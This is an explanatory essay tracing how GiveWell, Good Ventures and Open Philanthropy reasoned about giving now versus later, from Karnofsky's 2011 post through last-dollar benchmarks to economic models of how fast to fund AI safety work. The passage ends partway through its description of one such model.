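# Giving now versus later at GiveWell and Good Ventures, and the timing of AI safety spending

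## 2011–2015: Karnofsky's first answers for donors and for Good Ventures

Anyone with money for charity has to decide when to give it as well as where. Invested money grows, so a donor who waits can usually give more. The benefits of a donation made now may also grow, since a child saved from malaria may go on to earn a wage and support other people. Waiting also changes the options, because researchers may find better charities, a good charity may find another funder, or a problem may shrink until money does less about it. Philanthropists call this choice "giving now versus later". For a foundation with billions, this decision can determine how fast whole fields develop. Good Ventures, the foundation at the centre of this history, went on to fund work on the risks of advanced AI, where the time for useful spending may be short.

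GiveWell is a US nonprofit that studies charities and recommends the few where it thinks an extra dollar does the most good. Holden Karnofsky co-founded it and ran it with Elie Hassenfeld in these years. In 2011 GiveWell met Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had started Good Ventures and aimed to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes. By mid-2012, GiveWell reported, the two organisations planned to "act as a single team" where their interests overlapped. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises Good Ventures, grew out of this partnership. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025).

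### The 2011 post

In *Give now or give later?*, a GiveWell blog post of 20 December 2011, Karnofsky wrote about his own donations and said he had no clear answer. One reason to wait was that GiveWell was young and might well find much better charities within a few years. But its growth and learning depended on how much money its recommendations moved, so donors who waited for better research would also slow that research. Current opportunities might also disappear, because a charity could find a large funder, or the moment when money mattered most to its development could pass, as Karnofsky thought could have happened to the charity VillageReach in 2010.

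In the longer term, he expected giving opportunities to get worse. As the world grows richer and other donors give more and choose better, there are fewer people whose lives can be saved for a few thousand dollars. The philosopher William MacAskill later gave figures for this trend in *When should an effective altruist donate?* Over 25 years, average world income per person rose from $5,410 to $15,500, and the number of people in extreme poverty fell from 1.9 billion to about 1 billion. MacAskill also noted that some problems grow with prosperity. US farms, for example, raised 1.8 billion animals for food in 1960 and 9.2 billion in 2015. How fast giving opportunities worsen therefore depends on the cause.

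Karnofsky then compared the return on savings with what he called the "interest rate on empowering people". He argued that both returns arise because a person with more resources today can produce more tomorrow. But savers are paid for supplying resources and donors are not, so donors should find more unmet need and therefore higher returns. Interest rates were low in 2011, which seemed to strengthen the case for giving now.

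His other reasons had little to do with rates of return. He learned from giving, because having his own money at stake made him think harder about where it should go. He also worried that putting off giving for long might be an excuse never to give. MacAskill's answer to that worry is a donor-advised fund, an account that can pay out only to charities. Karnofsky's other reason was that charities plan around regular gifts. He decided to give a set percentage of his income every year, with exceptions for true outliers. GiveWell had been such an outlier in 2007, when several donors gave it large sums at once even though this meant giving little for the next year or two.

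A reader, Ron Noble, replied the same day with the Keeler–Cretin paradox. If a donor can save some number of lives now, investing the money for a year at a return above inflation will let them save more. The same argument applies every year, so the donor never spends anything. Karnofsky answered that the paradox disappears if saving lives has a return of its own. That is true only if this return is at least as high as the investment's, which he had guessed but not shown.

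Another reader, Steve, argued from the opposite side. He wrote that three growth rates matter: the return on savings, the rate at which giving becomes more or less effective, and the social return on a gift. If together they favour giving now, he asked, why not take out a huge loan, donate it all today and repay it with the money meant for later gifts? Karnofsky replied that the main reason to spread donations out is that donors learn how to give by giving. A third reader, Ian Turner, pointed out that borrowing usually costs more than saving earns. If the social return lies between the two rates, a donor should give everything on hand and borrow nothing. For someone on a salary, that is close to Karnofsky's idea of giving a steady share of income, but a foundation already holding billions would have to give it all away at once.

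### Whether good done now keeps compounding

A high social rate of return cannot last. At 20% a year for ever, a $1,000 gift would be worth about $83 billion after a century. Robert Wiblin (2015), in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, credited this point to Paul Christiano, who also wrote on the question. The benefits of a gift may grow very fast at first, but they spread through the economy and eventually grow no faster than it does.

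Wiblin illustrated it with invented numbers. The benefits of a cash transfer grow by 20% in the first year, 18% in the second and so on down to 4% in the ninth, then by 3% a year, the assumed growth rate of the world economy. Business investments earn 5% throughout. After nine years, $1,000 given today grows to about $2,750 of benefit, compared with $1,550 if invested, and the investment takes roughly 40 years to catch up.

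Carl Shulman objected in the comments that this compares giving with never giving. A donor who saves for one year and then gives gets the same early burst of benefit, but starting from $1,050. By the ninth year that donor is ahead, with $2,773 of benefit against $2,747. From then on the delay is worth about 2%, the gap between 5% and 3%, and a second year would add about 2% more. So the Keeler–Cretin paradox still applies, and Karnofsky's reply to it does not hold for donors who care about the long run.

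The regress can still stop if the opportunities get worse. Wiblin calculated that if the best ones lose 2% of their cost-effectiveness each year, the patient donor never catches up. He thought opportunities in global poverty could plausibly decline, since malaria might be nearly gone in a few decades, but he was not sure they would decline that fast.

One commenter noted that the argument seems to apply to investments too, because anyone whose investment outgrew the world economy forever would eventually own everything. Wiblin answered that investors collect their gains and can move them to the next promising project, while a donor's gains are spread among other people. In practice, fortunes are lost to heirs, taxes and revolutions long before they can grow as large as the economy.

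The economist Robin Hanson went further in *If More Now, Less Later*, arguing that any positive interest rate favours waiting if future need is as great as today's. He reasoned that people who save expect a later, larger sum to help them more than spending now, including any knock-on benefits. Recipients should therefore prefer the later gift unless they are saving nothing and borrowing all they can. Hanson allowed that recipients who borrow at a higher rate than the donor can earn may be better off with the money now. This exception is large for charities serving some of the world's poorest households. He also conceded that there is a case for giving now if worthy recipients are running out.

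By the end of 2013 Karnofsky leaned towards the view that waiting was better. In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations* he wrote that he tended to expect better opportunities later, even after allowing for the drawbacks of delay, and that Good Ventures or others would probably fund the best ones he knew of. He gave anyway, because skipping a year would not have felt right and he wanted to stay in practice. Timothy Telleen-Lawton (2013) gave stronger reasons for annual giving in *Some considerations against saving for next year*. He argued that early donations had given GiveWell the legitimacy it needed to find better charities, and that a simple habit spreads to other people more easily than a clever plan.

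### A budget and a benchmark

Habit and conscience may be enough for a person with a salary to decide whether to give now or later, but they are little help in deciding how much of a multibillion-dollar fortune to spend in a given year. In 2015 Good Ventures asked GiveWell to recommend an amount for its top charities, which could have absorbed up to $100 million or more. Karnofsky set out a method in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015).

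Karnofsky started with a budget, capping recommendations at 5% of the available capital a year until Open Philanthropy reached "peak giving", the rate that would use up Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy was still hiring and learning, and he expected it to reach that rate only once its staff was at full strength. He gave two reasons for the 5% figure. First, US law requires private foundations to pay out at least that much, so spending less would be low by the standards of large foundations, although most of the money was still personal wealth, which the rule does not cover. Second, 5% was roughly the return, after inflation, that Tuna and Moskovitz could expect on their investments, so the capital would hold steady while Open Philanthropy learned. Jamie Cassidy, a reader, thought it very conservative to give so little that the capital never shrinks.

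Karnofsky then set a bar for individual grants. Each grant should look significantly better than giving the same amount to extremely poor people, as the charity GiveDirectly does. He used cash as the benchmark because he believed a donor could give away very large amounts this way at any time in the next couple of decades. He admitted that the bar might be too low if much better opportunities turned up, but he could not yet see where several billion dollars' worth of them would come from.

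Grants that help Americans had to meet the same standard. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. The average American's income is about 100 times what a GiveDirectly recipient consumes, so a dollar adds about 100 times as much to the recipient's wellbeing. A grant for US criminal justice reform would therefore need to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar.

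Karnofsky loosened the standard for grants made to learn. He required no comparison with cash in fields completely new to Open Philanthropy, but in fields it partly understood, such as US policy, a grant had to be at least competitive with cash. This follows from his 2011 argument that donors learn by giving.

### The $44.4 million recommendation

GiveWell had four top charities that year: the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which funds bednets; Deworm the World and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which support treatment for parasitic worms; and GiveDirectly, which gives people cash. GiveWell estimated that bednets and Deworm the World's programme did about ten times as much good per dollar as cash, and SCI's programme about five times as much. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) ranked separate parts of each charity's funding gap, because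 the first million dollars can matter far more than the twentieth.

Karnofsky used two totals from that ranking, X and Y. X covered "must-fund" gaps, which consisted of money to help a charity grow or enter new countries, and $1 million for each top charity to give other charities a reason to try to qualify. Y was X plus other gaps that beat the cash benchmark and would suit individual donors. He said Good Ventures should give X or half of Y, whichever was greater.

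| Funding gap ($ million) | Size | Counted in X | Counted in Y | Good Ventures grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deworm the World, growth | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| AMF, growth | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| GiveDirectly, incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SCI, incentive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GiveDirectly, growth | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Deworm the World, possible need | 3.2 | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
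| AMF, expected need | 43.8 | – | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| SCI, expected need | 4.9 | – | 4.9 | 0 |
| AMF, possible further need | 24.0 | – | 12.0 | 0 |
| Total | 100.8 | 24.9 | 88.8 | 44.4 |

Half of $88.8 million is $44.4 million, more than $24.9 million, so the larger figure applied. GiveWell then allocated the money to funding gaps in order of priority until it ran out, with AMF's expected need only partly covered. AMF was left $27.5 million short, and GiveWell predicted that other donors together would give about $15 million by the end of January. Good Ventures (2015) made the grants as recommended, adding $250,000 for each of four runner-up charities, and explained that it expected the good done now to "compound over time".

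The 5% ceiling played no part in this result. The rule about other donors held the figure down.

### Splitting the gap with other donors

GiveWell had already raised concerns about other donors in its 2014 post *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"*. The post describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each happily fill the same charity's funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan has a reason to give nothing, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell preferred that each be open and pay half.

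Karnofsky compared three approaches Good Ventures could take towards thousands of small donors. Under "funging", it would wait until they had given and then fill the remaining gap. The charities would get all they needed. But a small donor's gift would only save Good Ventures money, which would give donors who understood this a reason to stop. Under "matching", it would add a dollar for each dollar from individuals, which would encourage them but let their choices determine how much each charity got. Under "splitting", it would commit to a fair share in advance and stick to it whatever others did. He chose splitting, at 50%, but called it far from fully optimal. The economist S. Nageeb Ali, whom Open Philanthropy (2016) consulted the next year, had never heard of the strategy but thought it defensible.

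Cassidy proposed that Good Ventures instead pay for all of the must-fund gaps and half of the remainder, or $56.85 million. Karnofsky declined because he wanted individuals to cover half of the whole pool in the long run, including the must-fund gaps. He also objected to funging for the donors' sake. If their gifts freed up money for Good Ventures, donors would in effect be supporting its entire portfolio, including controversial grants that many of them disliked.

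In *GiveWell*, the first of a series of critical blog posts, Ben Hoffman, who had worked with both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, asked why a foundation that could afford to fill the funding gaps should leave them open. GiveWell estimated that AMF saved a child's life for about $3,500, and by holding back, Good Ventures left small donors the chance to save lives at that price. "This also results in more children dying of malaria," Hoffman wrote. He thought crowding out small donors would be little loss, since donors who find one good charity fully funded will usually move on to their next-best idea. A reader of the post doubted this, arguing that many people who rely on GiveWell have no comparable second choice and that some would give less.

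Hoffman is more convincing on the 50% share. Five per cent of a fortune of about $10 billion is $500 million a year, while GiveWell's other donors gave about $40 million in 2015. In proportion to those sums, Good Ventures' share would be about 93%, and even allowing for an unusually good year, Hoffman thought it should be well above 80%. Karnofsky had picked 50% largely to avoid tailoring the number to forecasts of individual giving. That explains why he wanted a fixed share but hardly justifies setting it at half. Hoffman also thought the policy reflected needless suspicion of small donors. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two parties do best by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other, he would have cooperated first and watched whether small donors really withdrew.

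Hoffman, crediting Shulman, noted that splitting did not fully remove funging either. If a gap carries over, a small donor's $100 this year reduces next year's gap by $100 and Good Ventures' half of it by $50. GiveWell had acknowledged such a link in 2014 but considered it indirect and rough.

Karnofsky's main defence of holding money back was that Good Ventures would spend it later on the best opportunities it could find. His "extremely tentative" guess was that today's opportunities were better, but he thought waiting lost little per dollar. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman argued that this created a dilemma. If Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to the top charities, it had no reason to fund them at all, and if it would do less, it had no reason not to fund them fully. Concern for other donors' incentives partly resolves the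 dilemma, but the size of the loss from waiting depends on what a saved dollar will eventually buy, and in 2015 GiveWell's only stand-in for that was cash transfers. Good Ventures dropped the splitting formula in 2016.

Karnofsky does not mention AI in the 2015 post. A reader, Evan Gaensbauer, asked in the comments how a cash benchmark could apply to global catastrophic risks, whose probability and scale nobody can estimate well. Karnofsky agreed that the comparison was unclear. He replied that Open Philanthropy was still building capacity in that area and would set its bar accordingly, and that if necessary it would rely on "gut judgments" about what beats cash.

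Hoffman later sketched how timing might work for AI safety. While a funder is learning the field, its giving opportunities improve each year, so it should save or make only small grants to learn. If AI then nears human level and progress speeds up sharply, those opportunities quickly get worse, so the funder should have spent most or all of the money before that point.

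## 2016–2021: Comparing each grant with the last dollar

Between 2016 and 2021, Open Philanthropy looked for a better guess than cash transfers at what a saved dollar would eventually buy. Its staff called this the value of the "last dollar", the final dollar Good Ventures would give before its capital ran out.

### The rule

Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained the rule in January 2021 in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funds. She said that each year the funder should pay for everything it finds that seems better than its last dollar and keep the rest of its money.

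The rule follows from diminishing returns. A funder that takes its best opportunities first gets a little less from each further dollar, so the last one does the least good. If it makes an extra grant today, it gives up whatever those final dollars would have bought. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and expects to find, over its lifetime, $6 million of grants that do 20 units of good per dollar and $8 million of grants that do 10. It will fund all of the first group and half of the second, so its last dollar does 10 units. A grant on offer today that does 12 is worth making, even though better ones are coming, because there is enough money for those too. A grant that does 8 is not. (A saved dollar also earns a return, so the real comparison is with everything it will have grown to buy.)

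To use the rule, a funder needs to know how good its last dollar will be, which depends on how many better opportunities will turn up in each future year. Given Tuna and Moskovitz's plans, Cotra and her colleagues were thinking about the next 50 to 100 years.

The faster returns diminish, the more a funder loses by spending quickly. In a 2016 post on dividing money between causes, Open Philanthropy guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk, and that giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. On those figures, the extra money does a ninth as much good per dollar as the initial amount. Spreading the larger sum over ten years would do five times as much good as spending it in a single year, provided that equally good opportunities appear every year and that there are ten years in which to spend the money.

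### Four 10% chances

Open Philanthropy first applied this reasoning to a real decision with the 2016 grant to GiveWell's top charities. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) kept the 5% budget, which still had money left in it. GiveWell estimated that its top charities other than GiveDirectly did three to seven times as much good per dollar as cash transfers, so by the previous year's reasoning Good Ventures should have given them as much as the budget allowed.

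But Karnofsky no longer thought that cash was a good guess at the value of the last dollar. Open Philanthropy expected to finish investigating more than $100 million of grants that year, up from under $20 million in 2015, and he now found it easier to imagine spending billions well. He listed four ways this might happen: Open Philanthropy might come to put much more weight on people who have not been born yet; it might come to put much more weight on animals; an outstanding cause such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness might turn out to need billions; or something nobody had thought of might come up.

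As a very rough illustration, he gave each possibility an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities. The chance that none of the four comes true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that at least one does. Even if saved money did no good otherwise, it would on average do 0.34 × 5, or about 1.7, times as much good as a gift to the top charities today.

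The answer changes with the guesses. If each of the four has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 11%, and the value of a saved dollar then depends on what happens to it if all four fail. In the table below, a dollar given to the top charities now is worth 1.0, and a dollar given as cash is worth a fifth of that, a figure from the middle of GiveWell's range.

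| Chance of each possibility | Chance of at least one | Saved dollar if the fallback is worthless | If the fallback is cash | If the fallback is today's top charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3% | 11% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

With cash as the fallback, the break-even point is about 4.5% each, and nobody could claim to tell 4.5% from 10% on questions like these. The last column is more favourable to saving because it assumes the top charities could still use the money just as well decades later. In that case, a saved dollar can never do worse than a dollar given now, so any chance of something better is a reason to wait.

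The result also depends on whether the four possibilities are independent. If they were either all true or all false, the chance of at least one being true would be only 10%, and a saved dollar would be worth about 0.7 with cash as the fallback. Some overlap is likely, since the case for spending billions on AI risk rests partly on the value of future generations. These calculations also leave out investment returns and any compounding of the good done by early gifts.

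Karnofsky did not rely heavily on the arithmetic. He called his view that the last dollar would beat the top charities a "very tentative, unstable guess" and admitted it was little help in deciding on particular grants.

### Why the charities still got $50 million

By itself, that guess was a reason to give the top charities as little as possible, but Karnofsky recommended $50 million, roughly what they had received at the end of 2015. He had in effect accepted one side of Hoffman's dilemma, that the last dollar probably did more good.

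One reason was that the guess had reversed within a year and could reverse again. If Good Ventures followed it strictly, its giving could swing by more than $100 million a year each time, and charities and other donors could not plan around that. Karnofsky preferred to review the split between causes about once a year and to make any cuts slowly. The instability is a good argument against sudden cuts, but it would not justify giving $50 million a year indefinitely.

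His other reason was that the case for unconventional causes rests on many unusual premises, and he worried that he might be wrong about them in some basic way that a probability estimate would not capture. He wrote that he would fall short of his own moral standards if he gave nothing to "known, outstanding opportunities to help the less fortunate" to save for speculative projects on subjects like AI. He acknowledged that he had not fully examined this intuition. He also thought that most of the usual arguments for spreading money across causes stopped applying after the first $10–20 million.

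Karnofsky thought he had made a mistake by spending nearly all of his time on this decision thinking about how to coordinate with other donors, when the question of the last dollar was more important.

### Saving for AI while building the field

AI was part of the case for saving. Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He considered reducing its risks an outstanding cause but had seen few grants to make. He thought that in several years transformative AI might look more clearly imminent, and there might be billions of dollars' worth of useful work to fund.

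That work would need people and organisations that did not yet exist, so Open Philanthropy made early grants to build the field while saving money. A grant that brings researchers into AI safety increases the amount the field can use well later, which makes the saved money more valuable. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, the largest AI grant of 2018 was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

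### Separate buckets

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy gave up on having one benchmark for all its grants. Comparing every grant with a single last dollar requires a single unit of good, and the choice of unit was determining the answer. In one hypothetical example, a dollar spent on freeing hens from cages improves 1,000 chicken-years of life, while GiveWell's top charities need $500 to improve one human year. The hen campaign does 2,500 times as much good per dollar if a chicken-year counts for 0.5% of a human year, and no good if chickens count for nothing. Arguments about future generations raise the same problem on a larger scale. Allocating all the money by a single unit would have put nearly all of it behind one contested view.

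Open Philanthropy planned instead to divide the capital into buckets, each with its own standards, and to compare a grant only with the last dollar in its own bucket. It expected to recommend at least 50% of all capital for long-termist work, including AI safety, and judged this work by its effect on civilization's long-term future. Roughly 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant following GiveWell's recommendations. The rest was largely undecided, and Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final choice. Giving might not peak for ten or more years.

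Open Philanthropy divided the charity bucket's 10% in half. One half was a fixed 5% of whatever Open Philanthropy gave each year. The other half was a pot, and GiveWell could choose how fast to spend it, from five years to 50 or more. GiveWell chose a pace close to the fastest because it thought the benefits of giving now exceeded the likely investment returns, but it held some money back in case it found something exceptional within the next decade. After some smoothing and rounding, the top charities received $75 million for 2017.

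AI safety grants no longer had to compete with bednets, but if the long-termist bucket could not find enough good grants, Open Philanthropy held the leftover money for later. It also considered allowing trades between the buckets. For example, long-termist work might gain funds if the risk of civilizational collapse within a century looked higher than some agreed level, and lose them if it looked lower.

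In 2018 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to expand its existing work on nearer-term problems or keep the money for long-termist work, which was "less shovel-ready". Karnofsky reported that it had chosen to hold more in reserve. He said annual giving would stay above $100 million, but he expected no major growth in 2019 and thought it might be several more years before Open Philanthropy sought it.

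### A price for saving the world

The long-termist bucket was due to get at least half of a multibillion-dollar fortune, and it was not obvious that it could use that much. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she had tried to find out by looking for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", one programme that could absorb all the money with each dollar doing about as much good as the one before. AI safety was unsuitable because the field was small and its work was mostly thinking, which is cheap. Biology costs far more and already employs many people who could do useful work. Open Philanthropy had also looked at climate change, but thought it substantially less promising on long-termist grounds.

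Cotra chose research aimed at speeding up the response to new pathogens. Developing and distributing a vaccine or antiviral took several months to a year at the time, and she thought a great deal of money might reduce this to a month or a few weeks. The money could pay for stockpiles of vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, tools to sequence a new virus where it first appears, and better ways of predicting which drugs will bind to it.

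She assumed that the world would eventually gain this ability and that funding would only bring it forward. If it arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, humanity would avoid part of one year's risk of an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, from a pandemic. Dividing the cost by that reduction in risk gave about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point. At that price, the roughly $10 billion fortune of 2015 would have bought a reduction of 0.005 percentage points.

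Cotra thought this was quite good value, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's output. It looks worse to someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today. Reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 800,000 of them at $25,000 each, several times what GiveWell estimated for bednets. The programme therefore appeals mainly to people who care about future generations, which is the view the bucket represents.

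Cotra meant the $20 billion estimate to be conservative. She expected the real last dollar to do better, partly because the money would be spread over several causes and partly because she thought AI work was more cost-effective. Some readers were baffled because they took $20 billion as the price Open Philanthropy was willing to pay. Their own guesses at a sensible price were mostly between $100 million and $1 billion, and they believed that Open Philanthropy was turning down opportunities much more cost-effective than its supposed last dollar.

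One reader asked what use there was in a lower bound on how much good the last dollar does. It is of little use for choosing grants. A funder can reject any grant that does less good than the lower bound, but it cannot tell which of the remaining grants to accept. It needs an upper bound to do that, because it can safely fund any grant that does more good than the last dollar possibly could.

Cotra wanted the figure for a different decision, how much capital the long-termist bucket should get. If extra money would do nothing by a worldview's own standards, there is little reason to give that worldview more, and the pandemic programme was evidence that long-termists could use the whole fortune if they had to. The figure did not change the pace of giving. She said Open Philanthropy was already willing to fund almost any long-termist grant that beat the last dollar, but was limited by a shortage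 of people to fund. She had begun a second estimate, for AI, based on ten hypothetical programmes that would each take a tenth of the money.

### Five to ten years before transformative AI

For global health, a colleague of Cotra's was building a model that recommended giving away a steady share of the capital each year. Cotra did not expect a steady share to suit AI. She told 80,000 Hours that she expected more opportunities roughly five to ten years before transformative AI than either earlier or later. Before that window, funders know less about how AI will develop, there are fewer people to support, and later events may undo whatever a grant achieves. After it, so much other money may have arrived that each dollar adds little. Hoffman's sketch had a similar shape, but Cotra specified the years. She did not base them on a model of spending over time.

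Its dates depend on when transformative AI arrives, and Cotra had just finished a long report on that question. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast as in 2020, so that it doubles every two or three years. She estimated a median date of about 2055, a 12–15% chance by 2036, and a 70–80% chance this century.

With arrival in 2055, the window runs from about 2045 to 2050, which gives a funder in 2021 more than two decades to prepare. If arrival comes in 2036, the window runs from 2026 to 2031, and an earlier arrival would move it closer. Cotra's figures therefore implied a roughly one-in-eight chance that the best time to spend would begin within about five years of the interview, well before a peak in giving that Open Philanthropy had said might be ten or more years away. The value of a saved dollar is an average over all these cases, including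 those in which much of the money is still unspent when the window closes.

Cotra expected that the shortage of people to fund would ease over time. She thought AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways first, and that those failures would bring attention to the field.

### The 2021 GiveWell allocation

In global health, Open Philanthropy had a far better idea of what its last dollar would achieve, and the same reasoning led it to spend more. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021) revised the bar for grants. The unit is the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Each dollar of cash given to the very poor is worth about 100 units, which was the bar until 2019. Open Philanthropy then raised the bar to roughly 1,000, its estimate for the best work that GiveWell's top charities still could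 not afford.

The bar stayed at about 1,000 in 2021, but Open Philanthropy changed how it scored grants. It doubled the value it placed on a year of healthy life, from $50,000 to $100,000. A charity that saves such a year for $50 scored 1,000 on the old scale and would score 2,000 on the new one. Open Philanthropy also began to count fewer lost years for a young child's death, which offset part of the increase. Together, the changes effectively lowered the bar by about 20%.

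Open Philanthropy set the new bar because it had more assets to give away and expected other donors to give more to similar work. It had also become slightly more doubtful that it could spend as much as it needed to on much more cost-effective grants. When a funder's money grows faster than its excellent opportunities, it has to fund grants further down its list. The last dollar then does less good, and more of today's grants do better by comparison. In 2016, by contrast, Karnofsky had reasoned that if the last dollar would do more good, that was a case for saving.

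In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year, up from $100 million in 2020, with tentative plans for $500 million in each of the next two years. GiveWell had found many more programmes to support, including treatment for malnutrition and payments to encourage childhood vaccination.

Some of the $300 million was for later use. GiveWell planned to carry about $110 million of that year's donations from all sources into 2022, because it expected to find much better uses for the money over the next few years than the ones still unfunded.

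Berger also departed from the simple rule by planning amounts in advance and letting the bar adjust to them. He reasoned that if GiveWell found $5 billion of grants above the bar instead of $500 million, Open Philanthropy's other global health work would probably find more too, and the bar should rise. If GiveWell found only $200 million, the bar was probably too high. This did not apply to AI safety, which Open Philanthropy continued to fund from a separate bucket.

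## 2020–2023: Models of AI safety spending under an uncertain deadline

Cotra judged that good grants would turn up five to ten years before transformative AI. Between 2020 and 2022, other researchers tried to calculate how fast a funder should spend, starting from the mathematics economists use to work out how much a nation should save.

### A formula for patient donors

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, studied "patient philanthropists", who care as much about people in the future as about people today and may therefore invest for a very long time. In the simplest case, one funder has a fixed pot of money that earns a yearly return of r after inflation. The discount rate, d, is the yearly rate at which later spending loses value, which for a patient donor is mostly the chance that the money disappears or becomes useless. The number n measures how quickly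 the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. When yearly spending doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good if n is 1 and a quarter as much if n is 2.

Waiting a year increases a dollar by r and reduces its expected value by d. The donor should therefore move money between years until an extra dollar does r − d less good next year than this year, because moving it then gains nothing. That happens when spending grows by (r − d)/n a year. If the funder spends a constant share of its capital, capital and spending both grow at r minus that share, so the best share to spend each year is

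r − (r − d)/n

Frank Ramsey worked out the underlying result in 1928. Michael Dickens writes about investing for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020), he gives an equivalent formula and credits it to Trammell. Sempere's *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2021) gives the same growth rate for a funder that has money but no members to put to work.

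When n is 1, the investment return r cancels out and the best share of capital to spend each year is d. Suppose the only reason to discount is that AI might make money useless. If the chance of this is 2% a year, the funder should spend 2% of its capital a year, and if the chance is 20%, it should spend 20%. If returns to spending diminish faster, both shares move towards r. With n at 2 and a 5% investment return, they become 3.5% and 12.5%.

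Dickens's 2020 essay estimated the yearly chance of human-level AI from expert surveys, which implied 0.56% to 1.78%, and from the forecasting site Metaculus, which implied about 3%. If n is 1, the chance of AI alone would justify spending at most 3% a year. It would justify less if money could still do good after human-level AI arrived, which Dickens thought likely.

The formula also assumes that the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, but it may be low for a decade and then very high. Dickens found that a funder should spend more while the discount rate is high, but could not determine how much more. In one model, the best starting spending rate was 0.11% a year, barely above the long-run rate of 0.10%. In one of Trammell's models, it could be as high as the current discount rate.

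The best time to spend also depends on other donors. In the simplest settings of Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), impatient funders pay for everything early on and patient ones pay for everything later. This division would be poor advice for AI safety if Cotra was right that other people's money will arrive late.

A deeper problem is that the formula counts the good a dollar does in the year the funder spends it. Safety research builds up over time and does most of its good when powerful AI arrives, so a model of this research must include a deadline.

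### Dickens's deadline

In 2021 Dickens built a model to check whether funders should spend faster if they expect AI to arrive sooner. In the model, a funder decides once a decade, over two centuries, how much of its capital to spend on safety research, and invests the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, arrives at an unknown date. If the funder has paid for enough research by then, humanity survives. Otherwise, everyone dies. The amount of research needed is also unknown, so the model draws both it and the date from distributions that allow values many times the median.

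The funder aims to do as much good as possible after AGI arrives. The outcome's value is zero if humanity goes extinct and the logarithm of the remaining capital if it survives.

Under the model, if the median arrival date for AGI is about 2050, in line with surveys of AI researchers, a funder should save everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. Within a few decades of the median date, the funder should spend about 30% of its capital per decade, or 3% a year, and it should slow down later if AGI has still not arrived. If the median is a century away, it should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is only ten years away, it should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that.

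The rates are low largely because the funder values leftover money. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. Dickens changed this because a funder with only one possible use for its money will obviously spend a lot on it.

However, the logarithm depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If the unit is a dollar, a $10 billion fortune has a natural logarithm of 23, and losing half the money lowers the score by 0.7, or 3%. If the unit is a billion dollars, the logarithm is 2.3, and the same loss lowers the score by 30%. The unit therefore determines how much survival matters compared with leftover money, and changing it could change the recommended rate.

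A reader objected that AI safety lacked people more than money, and that Open Philanthropy seemed to base its spending rate on how many good projects it could find. Dickens reran the model with labour in place of capital, assuming that the field had 1% of the workers it needed and that recruiting and training gave a 20% yearly return. In the resulting schedule, everyone worked on building the field until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour went to research after that. Dickens also thought it more likely than not that long-termist donors were spending too slowly, although the model's spending rates were low.

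### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and cares only about the chance that AGI goes well. It can buy research, which includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI systems, or influence over how AGI is developed, through anything from personal contacts to new laws. With the default settings, three stocks change each year as follows:

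- Money grows by its investment return, minus spending on research and influence.
- Research grows by (research spending)^0.3, minus 3% of existing research.
- Influence grows by (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × c, minus 25% of existing influence.

The exponents on spending produce diminishing returns. Doubling research spending adds 23% to that year's progress, and multiplying it by ten doubles progress, as Open Philanthropy guessed in 2016 for causes like AI risk. Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years because the labs a funder influences may lose importance. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, which c represents. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2% as much.

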